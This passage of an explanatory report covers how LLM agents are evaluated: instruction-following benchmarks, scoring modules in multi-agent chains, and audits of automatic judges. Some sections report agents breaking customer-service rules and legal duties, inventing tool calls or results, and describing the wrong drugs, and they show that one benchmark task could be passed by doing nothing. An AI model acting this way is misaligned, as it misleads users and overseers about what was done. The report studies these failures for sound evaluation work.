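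IFBench scores have since risen substantially. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. With 300 prompts, sampling error alone is about four points either way, so the three are statistically tied.

Scores vary more by developer than by general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, published scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers put more training into coding and tool use, which does little to improve instruction following.

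### Constraints that need judgement

No simple program can check whether an email is friendly or whether a child could understand an explanation. The usual method is to split the instruction into yes-or-no criteria and have an LLM judge or a person answer each one. Take the instruction "Write a short, friendly apology that explains the delay and doesn't blame the courier." It becomes five questions:

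1. Does the email apologise?
2. Is it under 80 words?
3. Is the tone friendly?
4. Does it explain the delay?
5. Does it avoid blaming the courier?

The score is the share satisfied:

adherence = criteria met / criteria that apply

An email that does everything except explain the delay scores 4/5 = 0.8, and so does one that fails only to sound friendly, even though the customer may care far more about the explanation. The figure of 80 words is also someone's interpretation of "short". Narrow questions make verdicts more consistent, but whoever writes them has to decide what the instruction meant.

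InFoBench uses this design and, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions, an average of 4.5 per instruction, covering content, language, style, format and number. FollowBench instead makes the constraints progressively harder, so that evaluators can see where a model starts to fail. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench to test instructions that code can't check, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

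Experts write the criteria for some tests, as physicians did for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. Having a model write them is cheaper. For *OctoBench*, a test of coding agents, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft the checks from the instructions and from 16 runs of a reference agent on each task. People then reviewed the checks, and an audit found that more than 95% of those sampled were objective and answerable with yes or no. The checks could still be biased, because checks drawn from one agent's runs may reflect that agent's particular way of working.

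Agreement with human raters varies widely:

- Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, another test of coding agents, report 69.0% agreement between their judge and human labels over 919 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.52. The audit used a slightly different voting setup from the published results. When they swapped in a different judge model, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of 116 verdicts (kappa 0.16).
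- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, a test of regulated customer service, report 88.3% agreement with an expert on 120 runs.

The precision and recall published for CXBench imply that the expert marked 93 of the 120 runs as failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the expert 77.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.69. Yu and colleagues had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

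Testing a judge of adherence requires labels that record whether an answer followed its instructions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found an older test set, LLMBar, unreliable for this purpose because its labels record only which of two answers is better, and the better answer may still break an instruction. The paper instead introduces 820 cases with a label for each constraint.

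### Long instructions in AgentIF

IFEval's prompts average 36 words, while an agent's instructions can run to thousands of words, with the developer's system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request all applying at once. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected such instructions from 50 real agents, 40 of them on GitHub (including Cursor and Manus) and 10 in industrial use. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to resemble real ones.

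The 707 instructions in AgentIF average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. GPT-4o extracted the constraints section by section, and people checked them. AgentIF classifies each constraint by subject and by presentation. The subject can be formatting (such as a Markdown table), meaning (such as tone or completeness) or tools (such as which ones the agent may call). A constraint can be stated plainly, apply only under a condition, or be implied by an example.

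Code checks the simple constraints, and GPT-4o judges those that depend on meaning. Some constraints need both. For example, to check that an abstract has at least 100 words, GPT-4o finds the abstract and code counts the words. A constraint doesn't count toward the score if its condition doesn't apply.

AgentIF reports a constraint success rate (CSR) and an instruction success rate (ISR), which correspond to IFEval's accuracy per instruction and per prompt:

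CSR = constraints met / all applicable constraints
ISR = instructions with every applicable constraint met / all instructions

Six of the 15 models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | CSR | ISR | Formatting | Meaning | Tools | Plain | Conditional | By example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 26.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 43.2 | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.5 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 |
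| QwQ-32B | 58.1 | 27.2 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 43.2 | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 44.4 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6 | 24.9 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 19.9 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 43.5 | 53.5 | 36.6 | 71.4 |

GPT-4o scored 87.0 on IFEval and 58.5 on this benchmark. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current models. The differences between constraint types are more informative. Every model did best on constraints shown by example and worst on conditional ones.

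A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudges the condition or because it can't do what the constraint requires. To separate the two, Qi and colleagues took the cases that four models had failed, removed the condition so that the constraint always applied, and ran the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the model had misjudged the condition in those cases.

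Scores also fell as instructions got longer. Above 6,000 words, ISR was close to zero for the models examined. About a quarter of the instructions contain constraints about other constraints, such as a requirement to follow only one of several rules, and models did worst on this type of constraint.

### From single constraints to whole instructions

ISR is lower than CSR partly because an instruction counts as followed only if the model meets every constraint in it. If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it meets them all with probability pⁿ. Instructions in AgentIF have about 12 constraints on average. With 12 constraints and p = 0.95, the model would completely follow only about 54% of instructions (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

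| Success on each constraint | Success on all 12, if independent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

Real failures are not independent. If each of 12 constraints is met 95% of the time, the share of instructions with all 12 met can range from 40%, when no two failures fall on the same instruction (1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.4), to 95%, when all failures fall on the same 5% of instructions.

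OctoBench shows that failures cluster strongly. Its 217 coding tasks have 7,098 yes-or-no checks, or about 33 per task, drawn from system prompts, user requests, project files, tool descriptions and other sources. Three LLM judges read the full record of each run, and OctoBench averages their scores.

| Model | Checks passed (%) | Tasks with every check passed (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
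| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 28.1 | 0.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9 | 18.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 14.7 | 0.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

The last column raises the pass rate per check to the power of 32.7, the average number of checks per task, which gives the expected share of perfect tasks if checks were independent. All four models completed far more tasks perfectly than this. Some tasks are probably much easier than others, and one mistake can fail several checks at once. Estimating whole-task success from the pass rate per check would therefore be wrong, and evaluators need to measure both.

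Judge errors compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of the checks an agent had passed, and these errors were independent, a perfect agent would be marked as passing every check on only about 72% of tasks with 33 checks (0.99³³). Judge errors may therefore explain part of the gap between the two scores.

AgentIF pools the constraints from all tasks and calculates the share met, while OctoBench calculates a share for each task and averages the shares. If a model meets 10 of 20 constraints on one task and 2 of 2 on another, pooling gives 12/22 = 55%, and averaging the shares gives (50% + 100%)/2 = 75%.

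The individual verdicts can also help models repair their outputs. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of tasks that passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

### Standing rules for coding agents

A coding agent might follow a rule because it read the rule, or because it would have done the same thing anyway. Harness-IF tries to separate these cases. Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several user requests, and scored 256 different rules. The rules appear in the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, project files and user requests.

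They also ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what nine models would do by default. If at least five of the nine agreed, that behaviour counted as the default. For rules without enough evidence of this kind, they relied on labels assigned by other means. They then calculated a separate score for rules that go against the default:

| Model | All rules (%) | Rules against the default (%) |
|---|---|---|
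| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 |

Every model scored lower on the rules that went against its default behaviour than on all rules combined, by 5.8 points on average. The gap between those rules and the rest is larger, with success rates of roughly 72% and 84%, because the combined score includes the harder rules. To find out whether a rule changes behaviour, evaluators should therefore also test the agent without it.

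The Harness-IF ranking differs greatly from IFBench's. Claude Opus 4.7 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 20 points on IFBench but leads it by more than 10 on Harness-IF. Small differences between models on Harness-IF mean little, because it depends heavily on an LLM judge and the verdicts change when a different model does the judging. But a reversal this large suggests that skill with unusual text constraints is a poor guide to how well an agent follows working rules.

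Harness-IF's tasks are artificial, though Huang and colleagues based many rules on real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) instead studied context files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, that developers write to tell coding agents how to work in a project. They had a language model write a program for each suitable instruction to check whether it was followed, then ran the programs on code changes that agents had made in real projects.

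Across 2,053 instructions, the average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the rest. Rates cluster at the extremes partly because 26.3% of the instructions applied to only one code change, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%.

The checking programs are another source of error. In a manual review of 94 programs, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was to turn an example in the file, such as a particular filename, into a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Many programs returned a pass when they found nothing relevant, which can make compliance look too high. The 59.8% is therefore a rough estimate.

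Many instructions never reached this stage because you can't tell from the finished code whether the agent followed them. "Run the linter" tells the agent to use a program that checks code for style and errors, but if the code was already clean, the files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. Testing this instruction requires the record of the agent's tool calls.

Instructions from different sources can also conflict, and the evaluator then has to decide which one the agent should have followed. OctoBench keeps such conflicts out of its main tasks and tests them separately in 32 cases. All eight models favoured system prompts and user requests over project files. Harness-IF's conflict test, with nine older models, found that these three sources had equal priority and came ahead of tool and skill descriptions. Both tests are small, so they don't establish a general order of priority.

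### Operating policies

In customer service, some instructions are legal duties. For example, if a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment and the bank requires written confirmation, the US rule Regulation E obliges the bank to tell the customer about the requirement and give the address for sending it. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice leaves the same database record as one that complies.

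CXBench scores the result and the process separately for this reason. It has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Yu and colleagues turned the regulations into 53 rule cards, each linking a duty to the evidence that should appear in the conversation or the tool calls. A program checks things like order and tool permissions, an LLM judge checks statements to the customer, and the agent fails the process score if there is even one violation.

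Seven models produced 840 runs:

| | Process right | Process wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result right | 116 (13.8%) | 466 (55.5%) | 582 (69.3%) |

Four out of five runs with the right result broke at least one rule. The gap between reaching the right result and also following the rules varies by domain. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right result, but only 5.7% also followed the rules. Scoring the process also distinguishes models with the same result scores. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 did so while following the rules in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

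Some violations are more certain than others. Of the 466 rejected runs, the judge alone rejected 329, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99, so about 71% of the cases rest entirely on a language model's reading of the conversation. A rejection means that the run broke a rule as CXBench encodes it and is not a legal finding.

Scores depend on the choice of rules as much as on the judge. By default, the agent only prepares a form, and the software submits it after the customer confirms. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, the share of runs with both parts right dropped from 20.8% to 0.8%. Without the checks on how the form was submitted, the share was 18.3%, so those checks accounted for most of the drop.

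Two other benchmarks focus on the agent's actions. *Beyond IVR* (2026) represents customer-support procedures as graphs and scores agents on whether they follow the required sequence. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with customer records, reports policy compliance separately from the result. It counts an attempt at a forbidden action as a violation even if the tool rejects the call.

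### Instructions about outputs and instructions about tools

Many of the rules in agent benchmarks concern calls, and an evaluator who already scores invocation correctness may count the same mistake twice. The evidence needed to check a rule usually shows where it belongs:

| Instruction | Evidence needed | Score it affects |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in one sentence." | The output | Instruction adherence |
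| "Tell the customer where to send written confirmation." | The agent's messages | Instruction adherence |
| "Verify the customer's identity before a refund." | The order of the calls | Invocation correctness |
| "Run the linter." | The calls | Invocation correctness |

AgentIF's overall scores combine constraints on outputs with constraints on tool calls. Its tool constraints apply to calls, and the most common failures among them were using a forbidden tool and omitting a required one. Its formatting and meaning scores are therefore better measures of how well a model's output follows instructions than its overall constraint success rate (CSR).

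Format rules for a tool's arguments are harder to classify, because they concern how the model writes text but apply to a call. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tests them with the IFEval-FC benchmark. Each of its 750 cases gives the model one tool and a user request. The description of one parameter contains a rule, such as a ban on punctuation, that the request doesn't mention. The model has to rewrite the user's information to follow the rule, and a program checks whether the argument complies.

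No model scored above 80%. Averaging the published results for the 15 types of rule gives 79.9% for o4-mini, 77.7% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 66.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The averages hide extreme differences:

| Rule for the argument | o4-mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required title format | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Set number of words | 78 | 82 | 94 |
| Set spacing pattern | 98 | 88 | 8 |
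| Valid JSON | 0 | 58 | 68 |

A model that scores zero on JSON but does well on most other rules seems more likely to have repeated one misunderstanding than to have made 50 separate mistakes. Skripko removed tasks that were too easy for models, so these scores don't show how often models get argument formats wrong in ordinary use.

In most cases, these errors belong under invocation correctness. The expected argument for a weather tool may be "Paris, France", as in an example from *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), and a benchmark that compares arguments will mark "Paris" as wrong. The user never sees the argument, and the final answer may still be perfect if the tool accepts "Paris".

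Sometimes an argument of a tool call is also the output. When an agent emails a customer, for example, the text is both an argument of the call and what the customer receives. If the instructions set a limit of 100 words and the email has 150, it breaks a rule about the call and a rule about the output. An evaluator can avoid counting this error twice by scoring the recipient and subject line with the call, and the text with the output.

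## How is one specialised agent scored inside a larger system?

When specialised agents work in a chain, each one's output becomes the next one's observation. An evaluator who scores only the final answer can tell that something went wrong but not which agent to fix. Evaluators therefore usually test each agent, or module, alone by giving it a fixed input and scoring its output with a metric suited to its job.

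### What the final score hides

Suppose a system has three modules, all three must succeed, and their errors are independent. If each module succeeds 90% of the time, the system succeeds 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A system whose modules succeed 99%, 99% and 74% of the time also succeeds about 73% of the time, but almost all of its failures come from the third module.

Agents can also correct or ignore each other's errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same questions with and without an inserted error and compared what each agent received and produced. They tested six ways of connecting agents, using three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. In the single-agent case, the rest of the system usually kept the error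 out of the final answer.

Two systems with similar scores can differ greatly in how they handle errors. When all the agents saw the error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of Qwen2.5-14B agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a system built on the same model and organised around rounds of feedback.

A fault in one agent also changes the output of every agent after it, so the agent whose output changed most is not always the faulty one. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, picking the agent whose output changed most identified the disabled one 43% of the time. Subtracting the change each agent inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77%.

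### Testing ChatDRex one module at a time

ChatDRex helps researchers look for new uses for existing drugs. Its planning agent passes each request to specialised agents, which query a biomedical database, run network algorithms or search the literature. In *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*, Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2025) scored several of these agents separately.

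The test set has 400 questions, 100 for each of four tools. Closeness Centrality and TrustRank rank drugs, DIAMOnD expands a set of disease genes into a connected group, and DIGEST tests whether a set of genes share biological functions. Each question came with a precomputed tool result, so the agent's report could be checked against a known input. Tool accuracy measures whether the agent chose the right tool, call accuracy measures whether it made the right tool call, and answer accuracy measures whether its answer correctly reflected the result.

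| Tool | Tool accuracy | Call accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness Centrality | 0.99 | 0.95 | Not scored |
| TrustRank | 1.00 | 0.98 | Not scored |
| DIAMOnD | 1.00 | 0.96 | Not scored |
| DIGEST | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The first three tools have no answer score because ChatDRex passes their results to the user without interpretation. DIGEST returns statistics that a language model has to explain, which can introduce more errors. The 0.68 comes from experts, while an LLM judge accepted only 0.29 of the answers.

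The 0.68 score implies a reporting accuracy of either 68% or 86%, depending on which input the model received after a wrong call. If every question used its precomputed result regardless of the call, the accuracy is 68%. If a wrong call ruled out a good answer, the 68 good answers came from 79 correct calls, and the accuracy is 68/79 = 86%. Anyone reporting a module test therefore needs to state whether the test replaces the input after an upstream error.

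The near-perfect tool scores should also be read with some caution, because the questions contained keywords pointing to the intended algorithm. A doctor who has never heard of TrustRank would phrase the request differently.

Süwer and colleagues left out the literature-search tool, Semantic Scholar, because others had already validated it. But even a reliable search tool will find papers about the wrong drugs if the agent using it misidentifies them. In one of their example conversations, TrustRank returned the DrugBank codes DB00289 (atomoxetine, an ADHD drug) and DB00472 (fluoxetine, an antidepressant). Asked for research on these drugs, ChatDRex described the cancer drugs nivolumab and pembrolizumab.

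### Why a superset test rewards returning too much

ChatDRex's knowledge-graph agent writes a database query to answer questions such as "Which drugs treat COVID-19?" Süwer and colleagues tested it on 174 questions, counting an answer as correct if it included every item in a reference set. The agent scored an F1 of 0.74 on its queries and an accuracy of 0.83 on its answers.

Language models did much of the work on the reference sets, though the paper describes them as the work of human experts. Gemini wrote the questions, Qwen Coder turned them into queries, and DeepSeek removed implausible pairs before a final review and correction.

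Suppose the reference for a question about Huntington's disease contains five genes:

| Genes returned | Passes the superset test? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five genes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four of the five | No | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The five and 495 unrelated genes | Yes | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The superset test requires perfect recall but does not measure precision, so an agent could pass every question by returning the whole database. Süwer and colleagues' rules forbid inappropriate extra entries, but the matching procedure they describe tests only whether the expected entries are present, so enforcing that rule requires a separate check.

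Allowing extras makes sense when the reference may be incomplete. If the reference query missed a sixth relevant gene, an exact-match test would fail an agent that found it. Reporting precision and recall separately lets an evaluator see how much the agent added and then check whether the additions are right.

### Database agents

The standard metric for agents that query ordinary databases is execution accuracy. As *ReToolSQL* (2026) defines it, a program runs the agent's query and a reference query on the same database, converts both results to unordered sets of rows, and accepts the agent's query only if the sets are identical. Two differently written queries can therefore both pass, but a query that returns the whole table fails when the reference query returns only part of it.

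The metric still accepts some wrong queries. Because sets have no order, a list of customers "from highest to lowest spending" passes even if the order is wrong. A query that fails to exclude cancelled orders also passes if the test database contains none.

Spider 2.0 is a widely used benchmark for these agents. At its launch, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of its tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. The Spider 2.0-Snow version isolates query writing in 547 examples. XLANG Lab, which runs the leaderboard, lists a top score of 90.31%, followed by 86.28% and 84.10%. It doesn't rank entries that received the correct tables in advance, because choosing the tables is part of the task. Such a run is still useful to a developer as a module test of how well the agent writes queries once it has the right tables.

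Errors in the references are a serious problem. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries and 498 examples from BIRD, another benchmark. They found errors in 62.8% of the Spider examples and 52.8% of the BIRD ones. Correcting BIRD examples moved some agents by up to nine places in the ranking.

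If 62.8% of all 547 Spider examples had a flawed question or query and nobody had fixed them, an agent scoring 90.31% would have matched the stored result on flawed examples making up at least 53% of the full set (62.8 + 90.3 − 100). A high score may then partly reflect skill at predicting the benchmark's mistakes.

### Retrieval agents

A retrieval agent finds documents for another module to read. Precision and recall apply to these documents as they do to tool calls. If a question has four relevant documents and the agent returns ten, including three of the four, precision is 3/10 = 0.3 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. If the question needs all four, a recall of 0.75 may not be enough to answer it.

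Measuring recall requires a list of every relevant document, which nobody has for the live web. BrowseComp-Plus therefore uses a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp's questions about hard-to-find facts. *CORE* (2026) describes the current set-up as having 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with labels on the documents that contain the evidence. The collection also includes misleading documents that resemble the right ones.

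The benchmark can also remove retrieval from the test by giving the model all the evidence documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 14.58% when it had to search with BM25, a keyword-based method. The 79-point gap comes from searching, which includes both BM25's ranking and the model's choice of search terms. Newer models search much better, but the same comparison would still separate searching from reading.

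Supplying the correct input can itself cause errors. Given the evidence documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of the questions correctly and got about 139 wrong. On 50 of those, the documents were too long for the model to process at once. A real retrieval agent might have passed on fewer or shorter documents.

### Research agents

A research agent writes a long report, which can't be scored against a single reference answer. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, and scores the reports in two ways.

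RACE scores quality. An LLM judge rates the report and a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, using criteria and weights written for each task. The final score is relative:

RACE = 100 × report's score / (report's score + reference's score)

A report rated as good as the reference gets 50, and one rated twice as high gets 66.7, so scores that look close can represent substantial differences in quality.

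FACT scores citations by pairing each cited statement with its web page, removing duplicates and checking whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and effective citations is the average number of supported statements per report. In the original results, Perplexity's agent had 90.24% accuracy with 31 effective citations, while Gemini's had 81.44% with 111. These figures imply about 25 unsupported statements per report for Gemini and about three for Perplexity. FACT does not check whether the page itself is correct, so a supported statement can still be false.

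Later benchmarks use more specific criteria. DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no rubrics taken from expert articles. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses more than 2,500 criteria written by experts, some of which the request only implies. Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, compared its own system with three commercial ones:

| System | DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
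|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

The systems weren't all scored on the same set of reports, and a lead of 0.30 on RACE means little. There is a clearer gap between parts of the score on DeepResearch Bench II, where all four systems scored above 80 for presentation but below 47 for recalling the required information. The LongCat team didn't report FACT scores, so these RACE results don't show whether the cited pages support the reports.

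In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure only coverage. They built trees of linked topics from Wikipedia and turned every link into a rubric, producing 44,102 rubrics across 144 cases. Breadth measures how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows each chain of related facts. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth), calculated for each case and then averaged across cases. Claude Opus 5 leads with 57.04%, ahead of Grok 4.5 at 50.98%.

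DRBench Pro also tests some models with the same search tool and a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% in this shared set-up, which shows that a research agent's score depends on its search tools as well as its model. The gap doesn't prove that Qwen's own search is poor, because the rubrics come from Wikipedia and searching only Wikipedia probably helps.

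### Dividing the blame in a two-module chain

Suppose a shop manager asks for the total refunds in March. A database agent fails to exclude rejected requests and returns £5,200 instead of £4,100. A writing agent then reports that refunds in March came to £5,200. The report is false, but it matches what the writing agent received. If the evaluator gives the writing agent £4,100 instead and it reports that figure, the error came from the database agent.

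The writer will make its own mistakes on other requests, so the evaluator repeats the test on 100 of them. In this invented example, the database agent gets 80 right. The writer misreports 10 of the database agent's results, 8 that were right and 2 that were wrong, and it makes the same mistakes when the evaluator corrects its input.

| Database result | Writer | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | Real | 72 |
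| Corrected | Real | 90 |
| Agent's own | Replaced by a perfect writer | 80 |
| Corrected | Replaced by a perfect writer | 100 |

Correcting the database result raises the score from 72 to 90, so the database agent alone accounts for 18 points of the loss. The writer agent caused the errors in the 10 reports that are still wrong. Scoring the writer at the original 72 would count the database agent's errors against it.

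However, the split depends on the order of the repairs. Replacing the writer first gains only 8 points, and correcting the database then gains 20. The order matters because both modules failed on two of the requests, which succeed only after the second repair. The clearest report lists 18 failures from the database agent alone, 8 from the writer alone and 2 from both.

Blame also depends on whether the writer was supposed to check the figure. Like AgentHallu, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. Here, that step is the database query. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If the writer could have compared the £5,200 with the shop's accounts, failure wasn't inevitable until it wrote the report, so the writer is to blame under this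 definition. A test that always gives the writer correct input can't show whether it would have caught the error.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, applied this kind of replacement to a customer-service system with four modules. They replaced one module's output with that of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran the later modules again, and measured the drop in a failure index based on an LLM judge's ratings. With GPT-4o mini as the base model, the results were:

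| Module replaced | Drop in failure index |
|---|---|
| Router, which chooses the tool | 1.018 |
| Planner | 0.817 |
| Response generator | 0.589 |
| Query rewriter | 0.357 |

When Yoon and Kim replaced the router's output with the correct action, the failure index fell by 2.007. But when they added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt, the index rose by 0.243. Adding such examples to the query rewriter's prompt lowered it by 0.191, although that improvement could be due to chance. The replacement test therefore measures how much a better module would lower the index, but not whether a particular change to the prompt will improve the module.

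Early modules aren't always the main source of errors. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most failures that the system couldn't recover from began with the planner. But *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which uses a chain of models to process peer reviews, traced only 15.73% of the later errors on one path, and 3.17% on another, to items with an upstream fault.

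A better module score doesn't guarantee a better system either. The LongCat team scored its research plans before any report existed, by counting how many of the report's criteria each plan covered. Merging three plans into one raised coverage from 53.76% to 60.47% and the final report's score from 81.67 to 85.13. Another round of criticism and revision raised coverage to 63.14%, but the report's score fell to 84.34.

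## How far can the automatic scorers be trusted?

An automatic scorer can accept a run that failed (a false pass) or reject a run that succeeded (a false fail). People usually find both errors by reading complete runs and comparing their own verdicts with the scorer's.

### An audit of four benchmarks

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for 496 runs on four benchmarks. Three experts read the requests, tool calls, tool results, changes to the environment and final responses, which took 89 hours of work, or about 11 minutes per run. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%):

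| Benchmark | Scoring method | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | Program compares databases and checks messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5 |
| BFCL v4 | Program compares calls and simulator states | 200 | 40 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge reads the run | 95 | 29 | 30.5 |

The scorers were wrong on 16.3% of runs in the two benchmarks that rely mainly on programs and 22.3% in the two that rely on LLM judges, so replacing a judge with a program doesn't by itself make verdicts reliable. Each benchmark was run with only one agent (Kimi-K2.6 on tau2-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the others), and other agents might trigger different errors.

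In one false fail on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). The run failed because the scorer required the text "1628" in the answer. That total included the reservations the user was cancelling. The agent's calls and output were both right, but the reference answer was wrong. (The audit lists this case under retail, although it concerns flights.)

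In one false pass, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a person without calling the return tool. The unchanged database matched the stored end state, and no other criterion required a return, so an agent could pass this task by doing nothing.

In eight of the 11 wrong verdicts on tau2-bench, the scorer failed a run that should have passed. On BFCL, Vaghasiya and colleagues looked closely at 50 runs, 25 of which had officially failed. In 20 of those failures, the simulator's final state differed from the reference. Some of these agents had left out a required action, but others failed over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

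### Why LiveMCPBench scores vary from run to run

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising the day's news in a PDF, and 527 tools. Many answers change from day to day, so the benchmark uses an LLM judge instead of fixed reference answers. The judge reads the run and checks it against a list of key points, the steps or conditions needed for success.

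Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

That spread could come from three sources, only one of which is judge error. The agent could take a different route or get different results from its tools. The benchmark's default software also had a language model write a new list of key points for each run, so the same behaviour could be held to a stricter standard in one run than in another. The judge could also give a different verdict on the same run with the same key points. The 23 scores don't show how much each source contributed.

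The score from a single run has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. If two equally good agents each ran the benchmark once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 points, so a gap of up to 15 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging 23 runs reduces the standard error of an agent's score to 5.4/√23 = 1.1 points, but it doesn't remove the error from a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

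### What LiveMCPBench's judge misses

Mo and colleagues had tested their judge, DeepSeek-V3, against people on 190 runs by two Claude models. The judge agreed with them on 78.9%. The published success rates and F1 scores allow the counts to be worked out:

| | People: succeeded | People: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: succeeded | 116 | 26 | 142 |
| Judge: failed | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 130 | 60 | 190 |

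The judge passed 26 of the 60 runs that people failed, or 43%. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with people 68.4% of the time. The kappa between the actual judge and people is only about 0.49.

Mo and colleagues also checked whether invented tool calls or results misled the judge. They found 11 errors caused by such hallucinations, and the judge caught 8 of them (72.7%). They conclude that hallucinations are unlikely to distort the benchmark's results much. But with only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

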